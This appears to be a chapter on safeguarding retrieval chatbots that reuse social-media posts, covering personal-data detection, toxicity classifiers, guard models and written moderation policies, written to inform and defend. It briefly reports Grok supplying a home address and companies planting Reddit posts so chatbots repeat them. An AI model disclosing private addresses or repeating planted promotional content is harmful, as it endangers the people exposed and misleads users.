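Pattern matching is the easiest safeguard to apply. A British mobile number, for instance, is "07" followed by nine digits, and a short rule can find every number written that way. Similar rules find email addresses, postcodes and bank account numbers. Running these rules over Luda's reply database should have caught most account numbers written in digits.

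Pattern matching misses identifiers that people write in words, such as "oh double-seven hundred" or "the blue house opposite the chip shop". It also matches the wrong long numbers, so it may block a parcel's tracking code. In the table of invented posts, it would catch Dan's number but miss the other two posts.

A name-recognition program trained on labelled text marks words that refer to people, places and organisations, and the builder can then delete the names or drop the post. Capital letters help identify names, so "chris" in a lower-case tweet is harder to spot than "Chris" in a newspaper. The standard categories also omit much personal information, such as a diagnosis or the fact that two people are dating.

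Dropping every post with a name, as Prakash and colleagues did with their pairs of tweets, removes many posts a chatbot could use. RubyStar searched for tweets about Neil Gorsuch by name, so a rule against names would probably have removed all 26 of its candidates. The builder needs to separate public figures from private people. RubyStar already had a tool that linked names to Wikipedia articles, so it could have allowed tweets in which every name had an article. That rule would have kept Gorsuch and blocked Chris, as long as the tool didn't link Chris to an article about someone famous. It would also have allowed gossip about public figures' private lives, such as a senator's health.

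Even a filter with a small error rate can miss many messages in a large collection. Suppose 1% of Luda's 100 million stored messages contained someone's name, and a program found 95% of them. The program would still leave 50,000 messages with names for the chatbot to choose from. Park writes that completely removing personal data from free text is very hard in practice, and that companies struggle to judge how much removal is enough.

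Language models can check a post's meaning as well as look for names and numbers. A builder gives the model a definition of personal data and asks whether a post fits it. The model could recognise that the posts about sobriety and rehab are private, although neither contains a name or a number. The builder could also tell it to ignore public figures acting in their public roles.

This is probably the best of the automatic methods for posts like those, but it has two weaknesses that better models won't remove. First, the detail that identifies someone may not be in the post. "Number 14 had the police round again" seems anonymous until a reader opens the author's profile and finds the name of the street. Second, the method can wrongly flag song lyrics, fiction and jokes, where "my wife left me on Tuesday" may not be about a real person. Recognising personal data is also only useful if the chatbot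 then withholds it. Grok supplied a home address even though it could presumably recognise one.

### Deleted posts

Someone who deletes a post may be withdrawing permission to use it. *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media* suggests that researchers check before publication that each post they quote still exists, and remove any that don't. A chatbot can likewise check, just before it replies, that the original post behind its best candidate reply still exists, and move to the next candidate if it doesn't.

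A deleted tweet should drop out of live search results, but a chatbot with a stored collection, such as XiaoIce, can keep repeating a post for years after its author deletes it. As of 2025, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit tried to prevent this with terms that required developers to delete stored copies of posts that users had deleted.

Jo reports that Scatter Lab had failed to destroy the data of people who had closed their accounts, and had neither destroyed nor stored separately the data of users inactive for over a year. After the scandal broke, the company offered to delete personal data only for users who asked.

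South Korea's rules on this are changing. In an August 2026 interview (Money Today, *Song Kyung-hee*, 2026), the regulator's chair promised a right to have personal data used for AI training deleted. She gave priority to filtering and further training, and would not require every company to use "machine unlearning", which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. In the same month, parliament created a legal basis for using personal data to develop AI in the public interest (PIPC, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly*, 2026).

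A retrieval chatbot largely avoids the unlearning problem because its replies are stored in a database, where a builder can easily delete them. But deletion only helps people who know there is something to delete and are able to delete it. Chris, for example, can't delete his friend's tweet. Deletion also can't take back a reply that a user has already heard.

### Paraphrase

Even with the name removed, a search for a post's wording can find the original. Paraphrasing the post makes this much less likely, but swapping a few words may not be enough, because a search engine can still match the unusual ones that remain. The health-care researchers object that paraphrase loses people's own choice of words. That matters less here, because a chatbot's replies don't need to preserve evidence of how somebody spoke.

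A chatbot could turn "Six months sober today and nobody at work knows" into "Some people keep their recovery private from colleagues." This protects the author and stops the chatbot from claiming to be a recovering alcoholic. But the new sentence is duller, and a chatbot that rewrites every post this way loses much of the liveliness that made posts attractive as replies.

Using a language model to reword a post doesn't guarantee new wording. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* cites an estimate that at least 0.1% of samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, were copied word for word from its training data. A model given the original post may copy more, so a builder should compare the reworded version with the original before using it.

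Paraphrasing also does little to protect other people mentioned in a post. "A man has gone back into rehab, and his mother tells people he is on holiday" shares few words with the original post and would be hard to trace by searching, but a neighbour who has just heard about the holiday would still know which family it was.

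## Trained classifiers: how they score posts, and what they catch

A classifier gets its rules from examples, whereas a word list or a pattern for phone numbers contains only what somebody thought to write down. People label thousands of posts as harmful or acceptable, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its scores roughly match their labels. The classifier can then score unlabelled posts.

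### From labels to a score

The simplest kind of classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights in a post, and turns the total z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the total starts at −3, "you" adds 0.5, "useless" adds 2, "coward" adds 2.5, and all other words add nothing. "You useless coward" then totals 2 and scores 0.88, while "My useless umbrella" totals −1 and scores 0.27.

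Training sets the weights. The program starts with arbitrary weights, scores a labelled post, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the score closer to the label. It repeats this for each post, usually going through the whole collection several times.

Unlike a word list, such a classifier can count "useless" as weak evidence of harm without removing every post that contains it. But it ignores word order, so the sympathetic post "A coward called you useless" also scores 0.88. Neural networks reduce this problem by using the surrounding words. The classifier that Amazon built for its chatbot contest processes each sentence forwards and backwards, then calculates a score from both results.

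### Choosing a threshold

The builder chooses a threshold, and the chatbot drops any post that scores above it. The table shows how a hypothetical classifier might handle 1,000 posts, 50 of them harmful, at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful posts removed (of 50) | Acceptable posts removed (of 950) | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 47 | 95 | 94% | 33% | 10% |
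| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 67% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 25 | 2 | 50% | 93% | 0.2% |

A social network that deletes users' posts might prefer a threshold of 0.9, but a chatbot with many candidate replies can use 0.3 because it loses only a tenth of the acceptable posts.

The right threshold also depends on what the chatbot does with a flagged text. *Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest chatbot of the same name, from the University of Southern California, that used one threshold for both users' messages and its own candidate replies. If the classifier wrongly flagged a candidate, Viola chose another, but if it wrongly flagged a user's message, Viola answered with a prewritten line saying it was uncomfortable. That would puzzle or annoy someone who had said nothing rude, so a higher threshold for users' messages would have made sense.

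Thresholds don't carry over from one classifier to another. In *A Dataset and Baselines for Multilingual Reply Suggestion*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) filtered a set of Reddit comments and replies for testing reply suggestions. They used a threshold of 0.9 for Microsoft's classifier and 0.5 for Google's Perspective API. Together, the classifiers removed about 1% of the pairs. The researchers then read a random sample of 300 of the remaining pairs, found nothing toxic, and concluded that the filter had high recall.

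The check is too small to support that conclusion. It found no toxic pairs in 300 examples, but up to about 1% of the remaining pairs could still be toxic, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 1%, the filter would have caught only about half of the toxic pairs, even if everything it removed was toxic. When harm is rare, a builder has to read thousands of the remaining posts to estimate recall well.

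### Amazon's two-stage method

Labelled examples are expensive, and existing ones may not suit a chatbot. One widely used public set has about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where editors argue over articles. In Amazon's tests, a classifier trained on these comments caught only 41% of the sensitive utterances from the chatbot contest. Khatri and colleagues wanted training data that was closer to conversation and covered recent events, and far more of it than people could label by hand.

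The researchers used comments from Reddit, which is divided into forums called subreddits. In the first stage, a program calculated what share of the words in each of over 5,000 subreddits was on Amazon's list of offensive words. The share was above 1% in 144 subreddits and below 0.2% in 2,802. The researchers trained a trial classifier on comments from these two groups, labeling every comment from the first as sensitive and every comment from the second as acceptable. These labels are crude, since subreddits with more offensive language also contain harmless comments such as "thanks".

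In the second stage, the researchers used the classifier trained on Wikipedia to help select individual comments. From the most sensitive subreddits, they took 7 million comments that it scored above 0.8 and another 3 million that contained a listed word. From the least sensitive ones, they took 10 million comments that scored below 0.3 and contained no listed word. They then trained the final classifier on all 20 million, without labelling any Reddit comments by hand.

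The table compares the results on the 5,929 contest utterances, in per cent.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 99.4 | 24.6 | 0.1 |
| Classifier trained on labelled tweets | 49.2 | 65.3 | 23.2 |
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia comments | 99.5 | 41.0 | 0.1 |
| First-stage Reddit classifier | 85.4 | 85.4 | 5.0 |
| Two-stage Reddit classifier | 90.1 | 92.0 | 3.0 |

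The final classifier caught much more than the word list and the Wikipedia classifier used to select its training data, probably because a comment selected for one listed swear word also contains other abuse, such as "sicko", that isn't on the list. Across ten million comments, the classifier can learn those words and phrasings too.

A classifier can also learn that certain subjects attract abuse. In their report on the 2018 contest, Khatri and colleagues list "Jerusalem is the capital of Israel" and "Santa claus is the most elaborate lie ever told" among the difficult cases that only the Reddit classifiers, or only the final one, detected. Blocking the Santa remark is sensible for a smart speaker in a family home. The Jerusalem result is more worrying because the researchers suspect the classifier was reacting to the combination of the two place names and "capital". If so, it might also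 flag a neutral sentence about the city's history.

Several contest teams used the detector that Amazon built this way, while others found their own labels. Alana's team labelled contest conversations by hand. Carnegie Mellon's Tartan used Reddit's "controversial" score, which requires no hand labelling but measures controversy rather than harm. It would miss a cruel joke that everybody upvotes and may flag a polite comment about taxes.

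### What the headline score averages

Khatri and colleagues' headline result for the final classifier is an F1 of 95.5%. For precision P and recall R, the formula is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The word list has a precision of 99.4%, but its recall is so low that its F1 on sensitive utterances is about 39%.

The final classifier's precision of 90.1% and recall of 92.0% on harmful utterances give an F1 of about 91%. The reported 95.5% is an average that also includes its F1 of about 97% on acceptable utterances, which made up three-quarters of the test and so dominate the average. The 91% figure is the relevant one for judging how well the filter finds harm.

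The averaging also makes the improvement over the word list look smaller than it was. The published scores are 63.0% for the word list and 95.5% for the classifier, but on sensitive utterances alone they are 39% and 91%.

The classifier did less impressively on tweets, which are closer to what a retrieval chatbot reuses. It classified 87.7% of them correctly, but a program that called every tweet sensitive would have been right about 83% of the time, because that share of the collection was sensitive.

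### How much harm is left

Recall and the false-positive rate together determine how often a filtered chatbot still says something harmful. Let p be the share of candidate replies that are harmful, r the filter's recall and f its false-positive rate. The filter leaves p(1 − r) of the pool as harmful posts and (1 − p)(1 − f) as acceptable ones, so the harmful share of what remains is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

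Suppose 5% of candidates are harmful and the chatbot picks one at random, as RubyStar did with its tweets. The two-stage classifier passes 8% of harmful posts and 97% of acceptable ones, so the posts that pass include 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 of all candidates that are harmful and 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215 that are acceptable. Harmful posts therefore make up 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.9215) = 0.43% of those that pass.

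| | No filter | Word list | Two-stage classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one reply is harmful | 5% | 3.8% | 0.43% |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply in three | 14.3% | 11.0% | 1.3% |

The classifier removes over nine-tenths of the risk, whereas the word list removes less than half. The classifier would also remove about 7% of all candidates, or two of RubyStar's 26 tweets on Neil Gorsuch, which the chatbot can easily do without. Nearly four in ten of the removed posts would be harmless, compared with one in ten in Amazon's test, because only 5% of posts are harmful here, compared with 25.6% in the test.

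The 5% is an assumption, and no published count of harmful posts in a chatbot's search results supports it. The calculation also assumes that the filters work as well on posts as on the shorter contest utterances. If the classifier's recall on posts were 70% instead of 92%, the chance of a harmful reply would rise from 0.43% to 1.6%, and the chance of at least one harmful reply among three would rise to 4.7%. Raising the false-positive rate from 3% to 15% would increase the chance of a harmful reply only from 0.43% to 0.49%.

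In a real conversation, someone who keeps asking about a murder trial will get each reply from a pool with more harmful candidates than average. If 20% of those candidates were harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in three would be 5.9% even with the classifier. All these figures leave out harm that depends on context.

### Filtering twice

Google's chatbot Meena writes its own replies, but it learned to do so from public social-media conversations, and its developers published a clear list of how they cleaned them. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, removed a message if any of these conditions held:

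- It was very short or very long.
- Less than 70% of its characters were letters.
- It contained a link.
- Its author's username contained "bot".
- It appeared more than 100 times.
- It largely repeated the message it answered.
- A commercial classifier rated it potentially unsafe or offensive.

Only the last condition concerns harm.

When the program removed a message, it also removed every reply beneath it. Adiwardana and colleagues did this for simplicity, but it also helps by removing replies that agree with abuse in harmless words, along with replies that object to it. Google still had enough data, since 867 million pairs of messages and replies remained.

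Meena's developers added another classifier to check its finished replies during conversations. Two filters catch more harmful posts than one. If each missed 8% of them independently of the other, only 0.64% would get past both. The real figure would be higher because classifiers trained on similar comments tend to miss the same posts, such as calm, well-spelled ones. Adiwardana and colleagues don't report how many messages either classifier removed or missed.

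### Harmless posts with high scores

Cho and colleagues, who developed Viola, first used the offensive-speech classifier that came with Amazon's contest software. It flagged "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart", a remark about a video game, and the meaningless "justin you". They judged it too sensitive and replaced it with Detoxify, which was more accurate on their own test set.

"Kicked" and "butt" must be much more common in insults and threats than in friendly talk, so a classifier gives them high weights. It makes the Mario Kart mistake because "Mario Kart" may be too rare in the training data to offset those weights.

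The same process is more damaging when the word names a group. If most training comments that contain "gay" use it as an insult, the classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Jigsaw, the Google company that runs Perspective, found in its early tests that Perspective rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw published the finding and later ran a public competition to reduce the bias. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, the competition used about two million news-site comments labeled for toxicity and for the identities they mention. Researchers can use the two sets of labels to compare false-positive rates for comments that mention, say, Muslims and Christians.

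Dialect causes similar errors, and an average can hide them. Suppose a tenth of the acceptable posts are in African American English, and the classifier wrongly removes 12% of those but only 2% of the others. The overall false-positive rate is 3%, the same as for Amazon's classifier, so the builder sees nothing unusual. After filtering, the dialect's share of acceptable posts falls from 10% to about 9%. This small drop adds to any losses from the language and spelling filters.

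Bias can also make a classifier score abuse too low. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A chatbot with a threshold of 0.5 would block the English insult but repeat the Hindi one.

More balanced training data helps. Qwen3Guard's developers, who built the recent Chinese safety model, paired harmful and harmless examples that had the same structure, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model wouldn't treat "make" as a warning sign. A chatbot builder could similarly add a few thousand friendly remarks about beating someone at a game. Labels are harder to balance. Jigsaw's researchers found that raters' own identities affect how they label comments about identity, so classifiers trained on different groups' labels differ.

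### Perspective API

For most of the past decade, developers who didn't want to train their own classifier could use Perspective. Given a text, it returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for attributes such as insults, threats and profanity. The service started in 2017, is free, covers 18 languages and responds in about a tenth of a second. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and newspapers including the *New York Times* used it to moderate comments.

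Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and that the company won't directly help users move to another one. A builder with a stored collection of posts can still score it before then, but a chatbot that searches live and relies on Perspective needs a replacement by January 1, 2027.

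Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and argue that it was never fit for the central role researchers gave it. Those researchers used its scores as evidence of how toxic people or language models are, but several of the criticisms also matter for a chatbot's filter.

The most serious problem is that Jigsaw changed the model without offering numbered versions that users could choose between. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A chatbot that kept its threshold through such an update could start letting through many posts that it used to block.

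The meaning of the score is also in dispute. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) gives a common interpretation, that a text scores 0.6 if six out of ten raters called it toxic. But Hartmann and colleagues argue that the score corresponds neither to agreement among raters nor to how severe or common the harm is. Jigsaw's documentation says that it adjusts scores to a set of texts in which half are toxic, unlike any real collection.

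A classifier's score can greatly overstate the probability that a text is toxic when few of a chatbot's candidate replies are toxic. Suppose 70% of texts that score 0.7 are toxic when half of all texts are. A score of 0.7 then multiplies the odds of toxicity by 7/3. If only 5% of the candidates are toxic, the score raises the odds from 1 to 19 to about 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%. A builder who reads 0.7 as "probably toxic" would be wrong about eight or nine times in ten.

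This is less of a problem for a filter than for research, because a filter only needs to rank harmful posts above harmless ones. A builder can label a few thousand candidate replies, try several thresholds and keep the one with the best balance of errors, whatever the score means. But the builder can't repair a score that ranks posts badly. On tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave Perspective an F1 above 0.33 for detecting political incivility.

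Hartmann and colleagues also note that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text. Ordinary tweets are shorter than that, but a long Reddit comment could turn abusive after that point.

Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that it was worse than competitors that outsiders can't inspect. They also note that in realistic tests it detected hate speech better than academic models did, though still poorly.

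None of the replacements they consider meets all their requirements. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's public competition data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers only seven languages, and its developers warn in the documentation that it rates profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". OpenAI's free moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with its own. A builder can at least keep a copy of Detoxify that nobody else can alter or withdraw.

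### Guard models

Guard models label text as safe or unsafe under fixed categories. The best-known family is Meta's Llama Guard, which can check both what a user writes and what a chatbot is about to reply. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes Llama Guard as a shift from measuring toxicity to checking text against a list of risks.

The guard model Qwen3Guard could catch some polite posts that a toxicity score would miss, because its categories cover more than rudeness. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists violence, sexual content, self-harm, and the unauthorised sharing of personal details such as phone numbers and medical records among its categories. It groups insults, hate speech and stereotypes under "unethical acts". But no category covers medical advice as such, and a guard model may pass whatever its categories leave out.

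Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The builder chooses between two thresholds by treating controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To find controversial examples, the developers split their 1.19 million training texts in half. They trained a stricter and a more lenient model on each half by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples, then used both models to label the other half. They labelled a text controversial when the two models disagreed.

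ToxicChat, a set of real messages people sent to a chatbot, is probably the closest published test to short, informal posts. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, from the Qwen team's comparison. The last column averages the scores on ToxicChat and six other sets of user messages, most of which contain more explicit requests for harmful help.

| Model | Billions of parameters | ToxicChat | Average of seven tests |
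|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 53.8 | 79.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 51.3 | 75.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 | 72.9 | 70.0 |
| NemoGuard | 8 | 75.6 | 82.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 70.8 | 85.8 |
| PolyGuard | 7 | 71.5 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 8 | 68.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 8 | 82.8 | 86.3 |

The Qwen team reports a higher average for its own model, 90.0%, by using whichever mode scored better on each test. A builder has to choose one mode in advance, and either mode averages about 86%, slightly below PolyGuard's average.

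In loose mode, even the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat every rival on ToxicChat, scoring 77.7%. Both Llama Guard models did badly on ToxicChat, although they caught nearly all the requests in a test of blatantly dangerous ones. They may have done badly partly because their categories differ from ToxicChat's definition of harm.

Strict mode may still suit a retrieval chatbot better, despite its lower F1 on ToxicChat. It flags everything that loose mode flags and more, so its recall can't be lower. The lower F1 must come from additional false alarms, which do little harm when the chatbot has other candidate replies.

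*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, much smaller guard model, with 0.3 billion parameters. It calculates scores for all its categories at once, while most guard models write out their verdict word by word. Across four sets of chatbot replies, it averaged an F1 of 82.7%, compared with 84.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 70.8% for Llama Guard 4. It did worse on XSTest, which includes harmless text that resembles harmful text, scoring 74.3% compared with Qwen3Guard's 92.1%. Zaratiana and colleagues say they still need to make it less sensitive to harmless "trigger words".

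Neither comparison tests GLiGuard on ToxicChat or includes social-media posts offered as replies. A builder would have to test the classifiers separately on posts from the chatbot's own searches.

Speed matters most for a chatbot that searches live. On one Nvidia A100 chip, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds to check a short text, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426. In batches of 16, GLiGuard checked 253 texts a second and Qwen3Guard checked 19. At those rates, checking all 26 of RubyStar's tweets would take about 0.1 seconds with GLiGuard and 1.4 seconds with Qwen3Guard.

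Other tests suggest that large guard models can be faster. In *RealGuard* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter classifier took 68 milliseconds per text. *Protect* (2025), a paper from a company that sells a competing product, reports times of 23 to 138 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4 on a newer chip, with its answer limited to two tokens (words or parts of words). Hardware, software and the length of the answer probably explain these differences as much as the models themselves do. Even at 426 milliseconds per check, testing candidates one at a time would usually add less than half a second to a chatbot's reply.

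## Written policies: rules on sources and topics, and models that read a policy

A classifier estimates how likely a post is to be harmful. A policy determines what the chatbot should do with that estimate by stating what it may say, to whom, and from which sources. For example, a chatbot for adults can use a joke about hangovers that scores 0.2 for toxicity, but a chatbot for primary schools shouldn't.

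Many policies consist of rules that a program can apply without judging each post, such as a list of permitted forums. Some newer models take a written policy and a post as input and judge whether the post follows the policy.

### Choosing the forum

Sounding Board, which won the 2017 Alexa Prize, took most of its material from Reddit, but only from a few forums. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (Fang, 2019) lists "TodayILearned" for surprising facts, "ShowerThoughts" for amusing observations and "LifeProTips" for practical advice, along with seven forums for news, politics, science and sport. The chatbot used post titles but not the discussions underneath. After filtering, it had about 30,000 facts and 24,000 amusing thoughts.

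Most titles on the ShowerThoughts forum make sense without a thread, so using them avoids much of the context-dependent harm that comes with replies. For example, Fang and colleagues published a conversation in which the chatbot Sounding Board asks whether Clark Kent's eye doctor knows that he is Superman. Volunteer moderators also enforce rules about what a title must look like, which saves the chatbot's builders some work.

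The team had first tried ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Its posts were too serious, controversial and political for casual talk, and test users found ShowerThoughts, the safer source, much more engaging.

Alana's team made a similar choice. Its chatbot had given nasty replies when it used Reddit comments in 2017. Khatri and colleagues report that in 2018 it searched popular forums such as ShowerThoughts and TodayILearned for noun phrases from the user's message. These choices plausibly helped, but neither team published a count of harmful posts before and after.

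Restrictions on sources don't seem to have put users off. Over a month in late 2017, Sounding Board's rated conversations averaged 3.65 out of 5, compared with RubyStar's 2.57 that spring. But the two chatbots differed in many other ways, and Sounding Board's average leaves out conversations of fewer than three turns.

Restricting a chatbot to permitted forums limits the subjects it can cover. A chatbot with 54,000 facts and thoughts has nothing on most subjects people mention, whereas a live search finds something on nearly any subject. Permitted forums can also contain false claims or gruesome facts.

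As another simple safeguard, Sounding Board introduced borrowed facts with "My friend in the cloud told me that" and headlines with "I read this article recently". These phrases show the user that the words came from somewhere else, so the chatbot doesn't appear to be describing its own life. They would stop it from claiming to be a nurse, for example, but would not make bad medical advice safe.

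### Votes and planted posts

Sounding Board also required a minimum "karma", Reddit's measure of how far upvotes exceed downvotes. The minimum varied by forum. Fang reasoned that posts with less support were more likely to be dull or controversial.

A vote threshold is sensible for a forum of harmless observations, where readers vote down anything nasty, but elsewhere a cruel joke can win many votes. The threshold also drops new posts, which few people have seen, and good answers on obscure subjects.

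404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports on r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs. The forum's moderators said that companies selling hormone replacement therapy and peptides (short chains of amino acids, many sold without approval as treatments) were secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts. In response, the moderators banned all new posts about hormone replacement therapy or peptides in 2026.

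A post planted by a company can pass every filter described so far. It is well spelled and polite, reveals nothing private, and comes from a long-established forum. The company can also vote for it from other accounts. The post is harmful because of who wrote it and why, but the text shows neither. The moderators' accusation doesn't show how often the tactic works, but a chatbot that repeats one post is easier to manipulate than one that compares twenty.

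The ban also blocks honest questions, such as those about hormone therapy after the menopause, so a chatbot that relies on the forum will find only older answers to them.

### Banned words and subjects

Sounding Board's filter removed posts containing profanity, phrases such as "your mother", and unpleasant words such as "kill" and "suicide". It would therefore have blocked "Kill your foster parents", but also trivia about *To Kill a Mockingbird* and news that a country's suicide rate had fallen.

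Eve, a contest chatbot from 2018, had a more flexible word list. According to Khatri and colleagues, its developers divided the words into three groups:

- blatantly offensive words
- words that often occur near offensive language
- words that might offend a particular user, which Eve would discuss only with that user's permission

For topics in the third group, the rule depends on the listener. "Cancer" might belong there, since one user may want to talk about their treatment and another may have just lost a parent to the disease. Asking users whether they want to discuss the topic adds a turn to the conversation but lets them decide. On a shared speaker, though, the person who agreed may not be the only one listening.

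The developers of Ruuh, Microsoft's chatbot for users in India, banned whole subjects, such as sex, politics and religion. *Insights from Building an Open-Ended Conversational Agent* (Gupta, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) describes the chatbot's store of about 10 million pairs of tweets, apparently the same collection that Prakash and colleagues had filtered. The bans applied to both tweets in a pair, so they removed replies like "so true" to something vile. The developers also removed lines that a chatbot should never say, such as a promise to meet the user at a hotel on Sunday.

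The table tests four such rules on invented posts.

| Rule | Harmful post it lets through | Harmless post it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Use only chosen forums | A false health "fact" on a permitted forum | A kind answer on any other forum |
| Require many votes | A popular joke about a disabled singer | A correct answer that four people read |
| Ban "your mother" | "Your dad left because of you." | "Ring your mother, she'd love to hear from you." |
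| Ban religion | "People who dress like that shouldn't teach." | "Our mosque is running the food bank on Saturday." |

Banning a subject does the most damage when the subject is part of someone's life. The chatbot changes the subject when a user mentions chemotherapy, Ramadan or a same-sex partner, though it will talk about football. This difference can't be traced to any single post, and the user may reasonably conclude that the chatbot finds them embarrassing.

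Reclaimed slurs, which some people use about themselves, raise the same difficulty. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate them, separates two possible sources of error. The written policy may fail to distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack, or the model may fail to follow a policy that does. A builder can fix the first problem by rewriting the policy, but fixing the second requires a better model.

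### When nothing passes

Every rule that removes candidate replies makes it more likely that none will remain, in which case the chatbot needs a fallback reply. If Sounding Board found nothing on a requested subject in the requested form, such as a news story, it looked for any other kind of material on the subject, then tried other subjects from the user's message, and finally offered a list of topics. It always deflected sensitive questions, and it answered other questions it couldn't handle with a random prewritten deflection. Ruuh's editors also wrote lines for dodging controversial topics.

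A fallback reply is safe only if it suits the message. "Let's talk about films instead" is a reasonable answer to a question about an election, but it is harmful after a message about suicide because it ignores the danger. A builder therefore needs at least two kinds of fallback, one that changes the subject and one that responds to distress and says where to find help. The chatbot has to check the user's message to choose between them, and mistakes in that check matter more than a poorly chosen joke.

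### A nine-year-old girl

Liu and colleagues wrote a set of facts and opinions to suit RubyStar's persona, which they hoped would keep it away from controversial subjects. When a user's message was similar enough to an entry in this back-story, RubyStar answered with a suitable template. For example, it could answer a question about its political views as a child would.

The persona applied to messages that matched the back-story, and Liu and colleagues don't describe any check that a retrieved tweet suited the persona. In their example, a political question about a Supreme Court justice's confirmation went to the Twitter search, and the remaining tweets included one about the court's "conservative tilt".

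A persona can make a tweet worse. The invented tweet "Three glasses of wine and I'm texting my ex" is an ordinary adult joke, but it is disturbing from a nine-year-old character. To make the persona a safeguard, the developers would have had to check whether each tweet was appropriate for a nine-year-old to say. A word list can't be used to check this, and training a classifier to do it would take thousands of labelled examples.

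### Models that read the rules

A policy-reading model can try to answer such a question from a written description. The best-known one that developers can run themselves is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in two sizes in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with an ordinary classifier, which has to infer a policy from posts that people labelled according to that policy. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer supplies the policy with every request.

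In the set-up that Mozilla.ai documents in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy goes into the system message, the part of the input that holds standing instructions, and the post comes after it. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The chatbot's program looks for that word and drops or keeps the post accordingly.

OpenAI first built a similar tool for its own use. It trained the tool by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts, so the model learned to apply policies in general. As a result, a developer can change a rule by editing a sentence, and the change takes effect with the next post.

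Alternatives include DynaGuard and FlexGuard, which also accept a developer's own rules, and general-purpose language models with a policy in the prompt. Developers also don't have to write every policy from scratch. OpenAI released ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard that cover teenage users in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

### One policy, three posts

Suppose the builder of a family chatbot writes this policy:

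1. Reject a post that insults, threatens or demeans a person or group, even as a joke. Accept a post that quotes such a view in order to disagree with it.
2. Reject a post that reveals the health, address, finances or relationships of a private person whom a reader could identify.
3. Reject a post that would encourage the user to do something dangerous, given the user's message.

In this invented example, a user writes that her gran feels too old to learn the guitar, and the search returns three posts. The table shows what a model should conclude if it applies the policy correctly.

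| Retrieved post | Reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "My dad took it up at 74 and now he won't stop." | Friendly, and no reader could identify the father | Safe |
| "Pensioners and new ideas, a love story nobody has written." | Demeans old people without a rude word (rule 1) | Violation |
| "Jean Abbott from our choir started at 81, weeks after her stroke." | Names a private person and reveals an illness (rule 2) | Violation |

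All three posts would pass a spelling check and a word list. A toxicity classifier might catch the second but would probably miss the third, because its tone is warm and encouraging.

The builder then notices that the first post makes the chatbot claim to have a father, and adds a fourth rule: "Reject a post whose writer claims to have a family, a job or a body." The first post now fails too. Ruuh's developers used patterns for lines like the hotel promise, but patterns catch only the phrasings that somebody thought of. The written rule covers any phrasing, if the model applies it well. It also removes a large share of what people post, since most friendly posts are about the writer's own life.

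### How accurate they are

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under all of them. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports 46.3% for the larger version and 43.6% for the smaller. The gpt-oss models they were based on scored about 32%.

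These figures look worse than they are, because a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, the two versions had F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9%. Both scores are higher than those of most fixed-category guard models that the Qwen team tested on the same set, though Qwen3Guard reached 82.8% in its loose mode. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

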